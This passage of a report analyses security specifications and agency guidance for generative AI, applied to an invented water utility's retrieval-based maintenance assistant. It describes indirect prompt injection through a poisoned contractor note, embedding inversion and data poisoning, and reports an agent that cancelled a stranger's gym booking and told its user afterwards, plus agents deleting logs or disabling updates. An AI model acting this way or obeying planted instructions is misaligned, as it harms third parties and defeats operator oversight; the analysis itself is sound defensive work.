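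Their draft is most useful where it shows which existing practices need to change for AI. For four of the framework's six outcomes on identity and access, the draft's comment on securing AI systems is simply "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." The draft gives the other two its top priority. AI systems may need their own identities so that staff can trace each action to the system that took it. These systems may also need new permission policies because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

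Some of the additions do not work well for a hosted model. For incidents that involve AI, Megas and colleagues recommend reducing what the model can access, looking for the cause in the logs, and restoring a stable backup of the model. The utility can do the first two, but it has no copy of the model to restore, so it can only ask whether the provider still offers an earlier version.

The profile is also unfinished. Comments on the draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

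NIST does not check how organisations use either document. An organisation can adopt whichever of the overlays' suggestions apply to it, and its own staff or an auditor it hires would check the result. At the utility, the same people may therefore choose the controls, set them up and judge whether they work.

### FedRAMP, the Information Security Manual and IRAP

Outside checking is better developed for cloud providers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services on behalf of US federal agencies and issued new rules in June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels, while class A is a temporary step for providers that plan to seek a higher class. FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification, to distinguish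 it from the authorisation to operate that an agency gives separately.

The same rules turned a pilot called FedRAMP 20x into a widely available route, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced. Reviewers on the older route read long documents, whereas providers on the new one supply measurements under headings called Key Security Indicators, and software checks as many of these measurements as possible. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* requires providers to record how they will implement and validate each indicator, with clear pass/fail criteria. The indicators extend older work, since FedRAMP designed the first set to summarise security capabilities and align with SP 800-53. An independent assessor may supply part of the evidence, but FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider accountable for all of it. FedRAMP says it will stop accepting new applications on the older route on 11 June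 2027.

FedRAMP in effect reviews an AI service like any other cloud service, with one added requirement about data. In August 2025 it began to prioritize conversational AI services that federal staff would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, which include single sign-on, role-based access, and demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council. The only criterion specific to models is that whatever a model learns from a customer's data must not leave the customer's environment without permission. None of the five concerns hidden instructions or false answers.

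This approach has been fairly quick. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and about eight months later, in April, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x authorisation at the moderate level. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to complete the full process at the nearest equivalent of the old moderate level. According to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (2026), FedRAMP gave limited certifications to 26 companies, including Perplexity, during the pilot, and nearly 100 have entered the wider pipeline. A government that had waited for a separate AI specification would probably have reviewed fewer services by now.

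An operator should read such a certificate narrowly. OpenAI acknowledges a gap between its FedRAMP and commercial products, so a buyer has to check which one it is getting. The certificate also covers only the provider's side, so the water utility would still have to secure its index and work-order tool. Even on the provider's side, the certificate may prove less than it appears to. Dudley and Burke (2026) found in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* that FedRAMP had authorised a Microsoft product whose security its reviewers could not vouch for.

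FedRAMP does not bind an Australian utility. The nearest local equivalents are the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of controls from the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). Under IRAP, assessors endorsed by the directorate examine systems against that catalogue. The assessor reports the findings, and the customer decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the assistant's provider has an IRAP report, the utility should check that the assessor examined the model service as well as the storage and computing underneath it.

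### Least privilege, from the catalogue to the search index

Least privilege is the principle that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. In SP 800-53 it is control AC-06, which applies to users and to processes acting on their behalf. In the January outline, NIST extends the explanation to services, models and AI agents. NIST suggests that each automated part of an AI system should have a unique identity and an account with access only to specific datasets.

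The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn against, for example, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The maintenance assistant has the same fault, because its account can read the whole index. Only the application's code hides what the technician is not allowed to see, and a programming error could break that filter.

The utility can fix this by running the search with the technician's own permissions. When she signs in, the login system issues a short-lived electronic pass in her name. The application sends the pass with each search, and the index checks it against every document's access list before ranking passages. The application's own account then doesn't need permission to read documents. A separate program that loads new files still has to read the whole archive, but it never handles questions or model output.

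Suppose the technician is allowed to read 6,000 of the 40,000 documents. A thief with her password can now reach at most 15 per cent of the archive, whatever he types. A thief who copies the application's credentials gets nothing from the index unless he can also capture staff passes as people sign in. This substantially reduces the second-ranked threat, although the loading program's credentials now need the closest protection.

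The agencies warn about systems that verify permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. The index should therefore check the technician's current permissions at every search, so that if she transfers from pumps to billing, she loses access to the pump documents that day.

An auditor can test this setting by signing in as a technician who is not permitted to see the network diagrams, asking for them in several ways, and reading the log of retrieved passages. The result does not depend on how the assistant words its reply. Ordinary software makes the access decision, so the same request with the same permissions should give the same result. This consistency, which tests on the model lack, is a large part of the appeal of existing controls.

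The setting enforces whatever permissions the utility has recorded, including mistaken ones. If somebody filed the network diagrams in a folder open to all staff, the assistant will find them for anyone who asks, much faster than a person could by browsing the folders.

### Can old controls handle software that mixes commands with data?

Critics of this view object that older controls assume software keeps commands separate from data. SQL injection, a well-known flaw, occurs when a programmer forgets to separate them. A visitor types part of a database command into a name field, the program inserts it into its own command, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name only as a name. They cannot do the same with a contractor's note sent to an LLM, because the model receives instructions and documents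 as one sequence of tokens. Access control can keep the note out of the prompt, but it cannot stop the model from following instructions in a note that is already there.

For a control on detecting unauthorised commands, for example, NIST's January outline recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. That may work for a predictive model that takes in sensor readings, which should not contain words, but a generative model may also take in text such as a contractor's note. In such a note, "Open urgent orders for pumps 1 to 10" could be an attack or a sensible recommendation after a flood, and no list of forbidden commands will separate the two. NIST would promise too much if it carried this advice over to the generative volume unchanged. Megas and colleagues concede that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data and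 can be difficult to mitigate.

Supporters of existing controls reply that a model's access should be limited because it can be misled, and that the limit holds even when the model obeys an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If it had had only the insider's permissions, it could not have deleted the logs, however he phrased the request.

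The reply also works for some attacks on the water utility. Hidden text in the contractor's note might make the assistant copy the rest of its prompt into a work order that the contractor will receive. Least privilege does not stop this, but the prompt contains only six passages, all of which the technician may read, so the attacker gets some of those and not the archive. The utility can apply the same principle to the assistant's tool. If only dispatchers need to mark an order urgent, the tool should not have that option. Hidden instructions to create ten urgent orders could then produce only ordinary ones, which a dispatcher could question.

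The reply is much weaker against the threat that ranked first. A technician is authorized to read a contractor's note about pump 7, and the assistant needs no extra access to repeat a false shutdown sequence from it. She could be hurt even if every permission worked as intended. Supporters can point to other controls in the catalogue. NIST's candidate controls for the predictive overlay include one on the provenance of components and another that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. Those would stop a file from a stranger but would probably let the altered note through, because it comes from an approved contractor in the usual format.

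## The view that generative AI needs security specifications of its own

People who want dedicated specifications for generative AI argue that the older checks let the contractor's altered note through because they don't cover what a sentence in a file might make a model do. They say the checks also don't cover what a model might reveal to an authorized user.

Haryanto and colleagues base much of their case for SecGenAI on how generative AI differs from older systems. They argue that generative AI can leak data without the breach that starts a traditional leak. In model inversion, for example, an attacker asks a model many questions and infers some of its training data from the answers. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. Both attackers use the service much as an ordinary customer would, so the log may contain nothing that looks like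 a break-in.

The hosted model was not trained on the water utility's documents, so model inversion would not expose them. But the assistant could still reveal sensitive information by combining passages from those documents. A technician might ask why a pumping station failed last March and receive a summary of six passages, each of which she is allowed to read. Together, the passages might show that the station has no backup power supply, information the utility never meant to gather in one place.

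The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) likewise justifies a separate code on the grounds that AI differs from other software, including in its exposure to poisoned data and instructions hidden in text. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) maps known attacks to the layers of a generative AI system and concludes that many of the risks come from the system's structure rather than its configuration, which limits how far perimeter defences and written policies can reduce them.

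If that is right, a specification has to cover how the system is built, including which documents feed the model and what its output can trigger. The specification need not be separate, though, because NIST could put the same requirements in an overlay. The case for dedicated specifications therefore depends on whether they contain useful requirements that the general catalogues lack, and whether operators can carry them out.

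### SecGenAI's six components

SecGenAI, published in July 2024, was an early attempt at a security specification for generative AI. Haryanto and colleagues started from a well-known RAG design by Lewis and others, split it into six components and listed the weaknesses of each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help with the analysis.

| Component | What it does | Main concerns | Root causes given |
|---|---|---|---|
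| Query input | Receives the question | Leaks, injection attacks | Poor handling and validation of input |
| Query encoder | Turns the question into a vector | Unauthorised access, tampering | Unsuitable encryption, poor access control |
| Document retrieval | Fetches documents | Leaks, unauthorised access | Unsuitable encryption, weak access control |
| Maximum inner product search | Finds the passages with the highest similarity totals | Inference attacks, exposure of sensitive information | Weak data protection, no masking |
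| Sequence-to-sequence model | Writes text from the documents | Model inversion, manipulation | Too little training, including training against attacks |
| Marginalisation | Combines several outputs into one | Attacks on combined data, leaks | Poor methods of combining data |

Marginalisation needs some explanation, because many newer systems lack it. In the original design, the model works out how likely an answer would be if it had only one of the retrieved documents, and repeats this for each document. It then takes a weighted sum:

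P(answer | question) = Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

Suppose the search gives the current pump manual a weight of 0.7 and a superseded one 0.3. The model would produce the old shutdown sequence with probability 0.1 when using the current manual and 0.9 when using the superseded one. The technician would then get the old sequence with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, or about one time in three, even though the search ranked the right manual first.

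The utility's assistant has no such step, since it puts all six passages into one prompt. The table also omits two steps that the assistant does have: loading documents into the index, where a planted note gets in, and using the work-order tool, which turns text into an action. Because the table lists injection attacks only under query input, a developer who followed it row by row would check what technicians type but might never check what the contractor wrote.

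### Nine functional requirements

Haryanto and colleagues turn this analysis into nine functional requirements. They call their specifications minimum requirements and assume that the operator already meets the ordinary requirements for a cloud application, so even this dedicated specification adds to existing controls. The last column of the table below is a judgement about the invented utility.

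| Requirement | Purpose | Can the utility do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous authentication | Check throughout a session that the user behaves like the account's owner | Yes, with extra software |
| Adaptive authentication | Consider the circumstances of a session before opening data | Yes |
| Attribute-based access control | Decide access from details of the user, the application and the data | Yes |
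| Homomorphic encryption | Compute on data without decrypting it | For the search only, and at a high cost |
| Masking and tokenisation | Replace sensitive details with stand-ins | Yes, though some answers become less useful |
| Integrity verification | Detect altered files | Yes, once a file is in the archive |
| Mitigation of adversarial attacks | Detect and resist deceptive input | In part |
| Encryption of model parameters | Protect the weights from theft and tampering | No |
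| Secure training | Keep poisoned data out of the model | No |

("Tokenisation" here has nothing to do with the tokens a model processes. It means, for instance, storing "Site 14" in place of a station's name.)

Some of these are sensible and cheap. Attribute-based access control could enforce the same per-technician limits on the index that proponents of the previous view recommend. Continuous authentication suits the utility less well. Haryanto and colleagues justify it by the danger of deepfakes, which matters little for an assistant that staff use by typing. The software may also well lock out a technician because she types differently in gloves.

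The two requirements marked "No" are a more serious problem. Each requirement begins "The system shall", without naming the party that has to act. A company that runs its own model on rented machines could encrypt the weights on disk and control how staff retrain the model. The utility never handles the weights, though it can ask the provider how it protects them and put the reply in a contract. If an auditor asked for evidence that the weights were encrypted, the utility could only pass on the provider's assurance.

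### What it costs to search encrypted documents

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. SecGenAI requires it for data in use and suggests that it can also keep the index's document vectors encrypted. A thief who copied those vectors would then learn almost nothing from them.

An old and simple method, the Paillier scheme of 1999, shows both how this works and why it is expensive. In that scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to a power gives an encryption of the number multiplied by that power. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the entries of a document's vector and q₁, q₂ and so on are those of the question, scaled to whole numbers, then

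E(d₁)^q₁ × E(d₂)^q₂ × … = E(d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + …)

The right-hand side is the encrypted similarity total. The server has scored the passage without reading it.

Suppose the utility's 40,000 documents make 400,000 passages, each with a vector of 1,000 numbers. Unencrypted, at four bytes a number, the vectors take up 1.6 gigabytes. With a common key size, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, so the same vectors take up about 205 gigabytes. Each question requires 400 million of the power calculations. Assuming roughly a tenth of a millisecond each, one question would keep a single processor core busy for about eleven hours. Ordinary hardware can do the unencrypted version in a second or less.

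Newer schemes pack thousands of numbers into each encrypted block and are far faster, so these figures illustrate the burden but do not show how large it is in current products. Encryption also prevents search software from taking the usual shortcut of checking only groups of promising passages, unless the design reveals something about which passages are alike. Haryanto and colleagues give no figures for any of this and rate the cost of their most secure design only as "High".

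The benefit is also limited, because the application has to decrypt the six passages chosen by the search and send them to the hosted model as readable text. The provider therefore sees the same six passages with or without homomorphic encryption. The utility gains protection for the rest of the archive against somebody who controls the search server while it runs. If it worries mainly about a stolen disk or a copied backup, ordinary encryption of stored files protects against that with very little overhead. Homomorphic encryption is therefore hard to defend as a minimum requirement for a maintenance assistant.

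The Cloud Security Alliance's later *AI Controls Matrix* treats homomorphic encryption more cautiously, listing it under a control about training data as one of three options for high-risk cases. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) also advises organisations to decide how much delay is acceptable from whichever privacy technology they choose.

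### Is a curated archive a safe one?

Haryanto and colleagues present RAG partly as a security measure. They argue that curated sources reduce the risk of poisoning, because an organisation chooses what goes into its own archive, whereas a public model learns from huge quantities of unfiltered text. RAG has a security advantage here, since the utility can delete a bad document from its index in minutes.

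But curation has to be almost perfect, because retrieval concentrates the effect of a planted document. One false note is 0.0025 per cent of the utility's archive. Such a small share of training data would often make little difference, though a carefully designed poison might. But if a search retrieves the note for questions about pump 7, it makes up a sixth of the passages the model receives. An attacker who plants six versions could push the genuine manual out of the prompt. The utility could make this harder by limiting how many passages may come from any one supplier.

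Their requirement to verify integrity doesn't catch the note either. It relies mainly on hashes, short codes that are calculated from a file's contents and change when the file does. If someone alters a report after the utility stores it, the hash no longer matches. But the malware on the contractor's laptop altered his report before he sent it, so the utility would calculate its hash from the false version, and every later check would pass.

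Vectors need protection too, even though they look like meaningless numbers, because an attacker can reconstruct text from them. This is called embedding inversion. If the software that makes the vectors is publicly available, the attacker can run it on millions of sentences and use the results to train a second model that guesses the text behind a vector. The attacker then converts the guess into a vector, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess, repeating these steps many times. This may recover the gist of a passage but get details wrong, such as a valve number.

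This attack matters when an operator encrypts the text but leaves the vectors readable, or sends the vectors to a separate search company in the belief that they reveal nothing. A thief who takes the whole index usually gets the text as well and does not need the attack. Masking sensitive details helps against it, provided the utility does so before calculating the vectors.

Haryanto and colleagues praise RAG in one chapter and name embedding inversion, prompt injection and poisoning among its weaknesses in the next, but their requirements reflect the praise more than the warnings.

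### Zones, principles and two designs

The infrastructure requirements cover five areas: a sandbox for the AI application, database connections, network settings, defence against outside attacks, and backup and recovery. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach, so that a fault or an intruder inside it does little damage elsewhere. Haryanto and colleagues name Amazon Web Services (AWS) products for each area and exclude other clouds from their scope. An operator with another provider would have to find an equivalent for each product.

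They require a dedicated availability zone for the sandbox. In AWS, an availability zone is one or more data centres with their own power and networking, close to other zones but separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should not stop the rest. Customers run a service in several zones so that it can continue if one fails. Zones do not control who may connect to what, and programs in different zones can exchange data freely if the network rules allow it. An operator that put the whole assistant in one zone would gain little security and would lose the assistant whenever that zone failed.

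The mistake does limited harm because, alongside the zone, Haryanto and colleagues list measures that do isolate a program. These include separate subnets, rules on which ports and protocols may carry traffic, and restrictions on which identities may connect. They also have the application read from a replica of the main database. This would suit the utility, since a misled assistant could not alter the original manuals. But the replica updates with a delay, so the assistant may still retrieve the old page for a short time after an engineer corrects a manual.

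For governance, SecGenAI follows the ISO 38500 cycle, in which managers evaluate, direct and monitor. It sets eleven requirements, including fairness, accountability, traceable content, regular audits, supplier checks and clear explanations. It divides duties between provider and customer only in broad terms. Its comparison of cloud companies attributes to Google the three AI layers that Microsoft's documentation describes.

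Many of these requirements come from Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the Australian Privacy Principles, which are legal rules on personal information. Haryanto and colleagues give most attention to Privacy Principle 11, which requires organisations to protect the personal information they hold. For the utility, that would cover a technician's name in an inspection report but not a network diagram, which is far more useful to a saboteur. Haryanto and colleagues observe that the ethics principles are hard to turn into concrete security measures and that government guidance often lacks technical detail. They want to fill that gap, which is the best argument for writing something like SecGenAI.

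They offer two main ways to put it into practice:

| | "Ideal security" design | "Multi-tenant" design |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Large enterprises, government bodies, organisations with sensitive data | Small organisations, market researchers, small retailers |
| Security | High | Medium |
| Privacy Principle 11 | Reasonably compliant | Reasonably compliant, but "not trivial" |
| Cost to set up | High | Small for users, higher at first for providers |
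| Cost to run | High | Metered for users, fixed for providers |

The water utility belongs in both columns because it has 300 staff and rents a shared service, but also holds sensitive documents about a critical asset. Haryanto and colleagues suggest a hybrid for cases in between, and leave to future work a matrix for deciding which requirements an organisation should put first. Small utilities, clinics and port operators probably need that matrix more than anything else in the specification.

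SecGenAI grew out of a class project at RMIT University in Melbourne, with an industry partner. Haryanto and colleagues report no working implementation and no test against an attack, so their "High" and "Medium" ratings are opinions. An operator can use the paper as a list of things to consider, but should not tell a regulator that meeting the list makes an assistant secure.

### The UK code and the European standard

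The UK published its voluntary code on 31 January 2025, with 13 principles that run from design to disposal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had consulted on a draft with 12 principles. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that it received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, and that 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan for a code followed by an international standard. This suggests demand for the measures but doesn't show that they work.

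ETSI, a European standards body, adopted the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. The standard's principles are nearly word for word those of the code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw anything conflicting. It does not bind an Australian utility, but one could name it in a contract.

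Its clearest advance over SecGenAI is that nearly every provision names who must act. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data it uses. Where model weights could be confidential, for example, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". The provider holds the weights of the utility's model, so this duty falls on the party that can carry it out. The roles are harder to separate for the utility, which built its own assistant and so probably counts as a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. It has to work out which developer duties concern the application and which concern the model.

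ETSI also addresses a problem particular to hosted models, which is that the provider can change them. A system operator must rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use and tell its users before updating a model. Developers should treat a major update as a new version, test it again, and help operators assess changes, for instance through early access or numbered versions of the interface. These provisions for developers are recommendations, because the standard uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A provider could therefore meet every requirement and still replace the model behind the assistant without giving the utility a chance to try the new one.

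The standard covers the altered note less fully. ETSI (2026) presented the standard as a response to risks that traditional software did not pose, and its introduction lists indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the model reads, among them. However, none of the provisions mention indirect prompt injection. The standard also defines data poisoning as malicious data in training datasets, and the utility's index is not one. A general provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, which would include the note, but it gives no method and no measure of success. ETSI puts examples and methods of assessment in two companion documents.

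That vagueness is partly deliberate, since the standard sets high-level baseline requirements for every kind of AI. It also lets ETSI avoid SecGenAI's error of prescribing a technique that most operators could not use. The standard also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls.

### Two hundred and forty-seven controls

The *AI Controls Matrix* is much more detailed. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), an account by an analyst at the alliance, reports that version 1.1 was released in June 2026 and has 247 controls in 18 domains. One domain, Model Security, deals specifically with AI models and contains 13 of the controls. Other AI controls are spread across the remaining domains. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the control titles in an earlier version, which cover agent boundaries, AI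 sandboxing and output monitoring as well as general security controls such as clean desks, cabling and lock screens.

The matrix includes the ordinary controls because it contains all of the alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix. Bregkou presents this as an advantage, since an organisation that already uses the older matrix can extend it without starting again. The UK government similarly calls its code an addendum to a code for software in general. In practice, the leading dedicated specifications are therefore extensions too, and they differ less from NIST's overlays than the debate suggests. For a utility in late 2026, the more important difference may be that the matrix is finished.

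Bregkou's five comparisons with other documents show roughly how much of the matrix is new. She finds that 110 of the 247 controls have no counterpart in NIST's AI risk framework and its companion for generative AI. This is weaker support for a dedicated specification than it appears because, as she explains, NIST leaves infrastructure security to SP 800-53. A comparison with SP 800-53 itself would be a fairer test, but she does not report one.

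Bregkou also compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. She finds 104 controls with no counterpart, but 97 of them cover matters such as buildings, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves to general security standards. The other seven are specific to AI and include a control against prompt injection, a safe file format for models, and tests of how staff respond to AI incidents. Bregkou works for the organisation that promotes the matrix, but even by her count, two specifications written for AI agree on most of what AI requires. The AI-specific part seems fairly small, which makes it easier both to add to existing controls and to write as a separate specification.

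### Data poisoning, followed through two roles

The matrix comes with separate guidelines for five roles. An application provider builds AI applications on top of models, and an AI customer consumes AI services. The utility is both, because it built the assistant and rents the model. The control numbered DSP-21 tells organisations to prevent data poisoning in AI models and to keep looking for it. The guidelines for application providers and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) give different duties under this control:

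| Duty specific to the role | Application provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Check the quality and integrity of data at its source | Yes | No |
| Log who accessed, changed or submitted data | Yes | No |
| Report unusual behaviour to the model provider | Yes | Yes |
| Review outputs periodically against expected results | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor outputs for illogical or unexpected results | No | Yes |

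As an application provider, the utility would examine the contractor's report before indexing it. Software that looks for unusual patterns would probably miss one changed step in a shutdown sequence, because the rest of the report is genuine. Once anyone found the false step, the utility could use the log to find every file from the same contractor's account and remove them all from the index that afternoon.

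As an AI customer, the utility would rely on people to notice a bad answer. A technician who knows pump 7 might see that the sequence opens a valve too early and report it, but a new employee might miss the error. The duty to inform the model provider achieves little here because the model is working normally and the provider has no access to the index.

The roles also overlap more than the table shows. Both guidelines add a longer list for "all actors", which repeats the logging duty and includes vetting sources, tracing where data came from and checking digital signatures. A company that only subscribes to a finished chatbot would struggle to do most of this. A signature also wouldn't expose the altered note if the contractor signed the report without noticing the change.

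Another control, DSP-23, fits the problem better. It covers "augmentation data" as well as training data, which presumably includes documents fetched for a prompt, and it calls for numbered versions, restrictions on changes and approval before anyone modifies a dataset. If the utility has an earlier version of the contractor's report, an approver can compare the two and see the altered step. If the report is new, the approver has to know the pump well enough to spot a wrong step. Nobody in a utility of 300 people can read every incoming file that closely, but a maintenance engineer could read the few that contain shutdown sequences.

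## The view that generative AI should advise but not control essential functions

An engineer who reads every new shutdown sequence will still miss some errors, and the hosted model can add more. Some specialists therefore want to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. They argue that generative AI may search, summarise and recommend, but that people and conventional automation should control pumps, valves and chemical doses.

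National cyber agencies make the most detailed case for this view, in the same two joint documents that call for extending existing controls. An operator can extend those controls and also limit AI to an advisory role. The agencies' advice is slightly less strict than "advise but not control", because they rule out some uses almost completely but accept others if a person can intervene.

### Why LLMs should not make safety decisions

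CISA and its partners organise their 2025 guidance on AI in OT around four principles. Operators should understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular job, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second principle, they should check whether an established technology already meets the need before they try AI.

The agencies give their firmest advice in their table of risks, writing that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that a model can hallucinate and give operators false information. They expect the results to include unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production. A mistake may also cascade where one automated action triggers the next.

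The agencies also say that an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls and may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that engineers may be unable to trace why it made a decision. They consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

A conventional cut-out might stop a pump when its bearing reaches 95 degrees. An engineer can test it by heating the sensor and watching the pump stop, and can expect the same result next month. An LLM's answers can vary, so one successful test would not give the engineer the same confidence.

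"Safety decisions" is a narrower category than control. Software that runs pumps when electricity is cheap controls equipment, but it may not be making safety decisions if independent cut-outs keep the tanks within their limits. For such uses, the agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision), because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

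### Data out, no access back in

The agencies recommend that the plant push data to the AI system so that the system needs no lasting access to the plant. The water utility's one-way export already follows this pattern. To follow the advice fully, the utility would run a program on the plant side that copies the readings from the historian to a staging server between the plant and business networks and logs what it sends.

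The protection depends on how the utility builds the export. On an ordinary network connection, replies travel back even when the plant side starts the transfer, so a flaw in the sending program could still let an attacker in. A data diode physically removes the return path because it has only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. This also means the plant gets no confirmation that a reading arrived. To compensate, the plant can number the readings and send each one twice, and the assistant can show technicians the time of the latest reading received.

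Before an AI system goes into a working plant, the agencies want operators to test it on separate equipment, starting with simple simulations and moving to ones that include real hardware, such as a controller connected to a simulated pump. Once the system is running, operators should log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. They should also know how many false alarms it raises compared with the number of real faults.

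Suppose a utility has 200 pumps, two of which will fail next month. A model that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy pumps would raise, on average, 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real, and crews might soon start to ignore them.

Operators should also set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Manual control works only if staff still have the skills for it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills, and they suggest training staff to check its output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, a technician can hold a hand near pump 7's bearing housing to feel whether it is hot.

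The agencies' worked example leaves out part of this danger. In it, a fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25 per cent. The only risk listed is that staff may replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if staff have stopped inspecting the generator because they expect a warning.

### Five ways an agent can go wrong

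The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners deals with agents in IT systems generally. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each one:

| Risk group | Example in the guidance | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers | It has far more access than it needs, and an attacker inherits that access |
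| Design and configuration | An agent handles customer support with a poorly vetted scheduling tool | An attacker uses permissions approved at start-up, then reaches the agents for billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent has the goal of maximising a system's uptime | It turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Planning, retrieval and execution agents pass unclear tasks to one another | They overload the system, and some accept others' invented outputs as true |
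| Accountability | Several agents together approve a payment or update a record wrongly | Scattered logs hide which of them caused the error |

In the purchasing example, an organisation gives its agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alert because the log shows a trusted agent acting within its permissions. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", meaning that someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them.

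The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing, since dropping it may carry less risk than automating it. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

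### A gym booking nobody could undo

An incident in August 2026 showed how an agent can do harm on an ordinary errand. An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant, which ran on OpenClaw, to book him into a morning gym class. It booked him in months ahead, which the gym did not allow. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and when he asked about moving up, the assistant cancelled the place of the person at the top. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes messages in which the assistant told him that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, that he was now third, and that the assistant could not put the other person back.

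The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued a reminder on 11 August, a day after ABC News reported the case. It described the risk as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It repeated the advice on low-risk tasks and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, especially when they may affect other people.

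The directorate relied on the news report and did not describe any investigation of its own. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack. One user's account cannot show how often agents behave like this, but it suggests that approval has to come before the agent acts. Andrew was in the conversation throughout, and the assistant still told him about the cancellation only afterwards.

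The joint guidance on agents recommends that high-impact actions wait for a person's approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. In the water utility, the work-order system should hold certain requests until a dispatcher releases them, even if the model's output describes them as urgent.

### What the water utility could keep

Neither document discusses an assistant quite like the utility's, so the results below are a judgement about how their advice applies.

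| Function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find manuals and summarise ordinary reports | Passes | Staff can open the source and check |
| Search network diagrams through the hosted model | Fails | The material is sensitive and goes to an outside company |
| Suggest that pump 7 needs inspection | Passes | An engineer decides, and can check other readings |
| Open an ordinary work order | Passes if a dispatcher approves it | The dispatcher can cancel it before a crew leaves |
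| Open many orders at once, or cancel one | Fails without approval | It could leave a failing pump unattended |
| Give a shutdown sequence | Passes only if it sends the technician to the controlled manual | A wrong step could injure her |
| Declare equipment safe to work on | Fails | This is a safety decision |
| Start a pump or change a chlorine dose | Fails | The model would be controlling a physical process |

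The network diagrams don't meet the "non-sensitive" requirement, even though the assistant only reads them. CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially in environments that an outside party hosts or controls. The utility could leave the diagrams out of the index and keep most of the assistant's usefulness, because technicians ask about bearings far more often than about network layout. A strict reading of "non-sensitive" would also exclude many inspection reports, and the assistant would lose much of its value.

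The shutdown sequence is the hardest case. The assistant only advises and the technician formally decides, but if she has no other source in front of her, the model's output in effect determines what she does. The one-way export does not help, because she carries the advice back into the plant herself.

### Do people check what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, such as a wrong step in a shutdown procedure. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a failing pump, because the system did not flag it.

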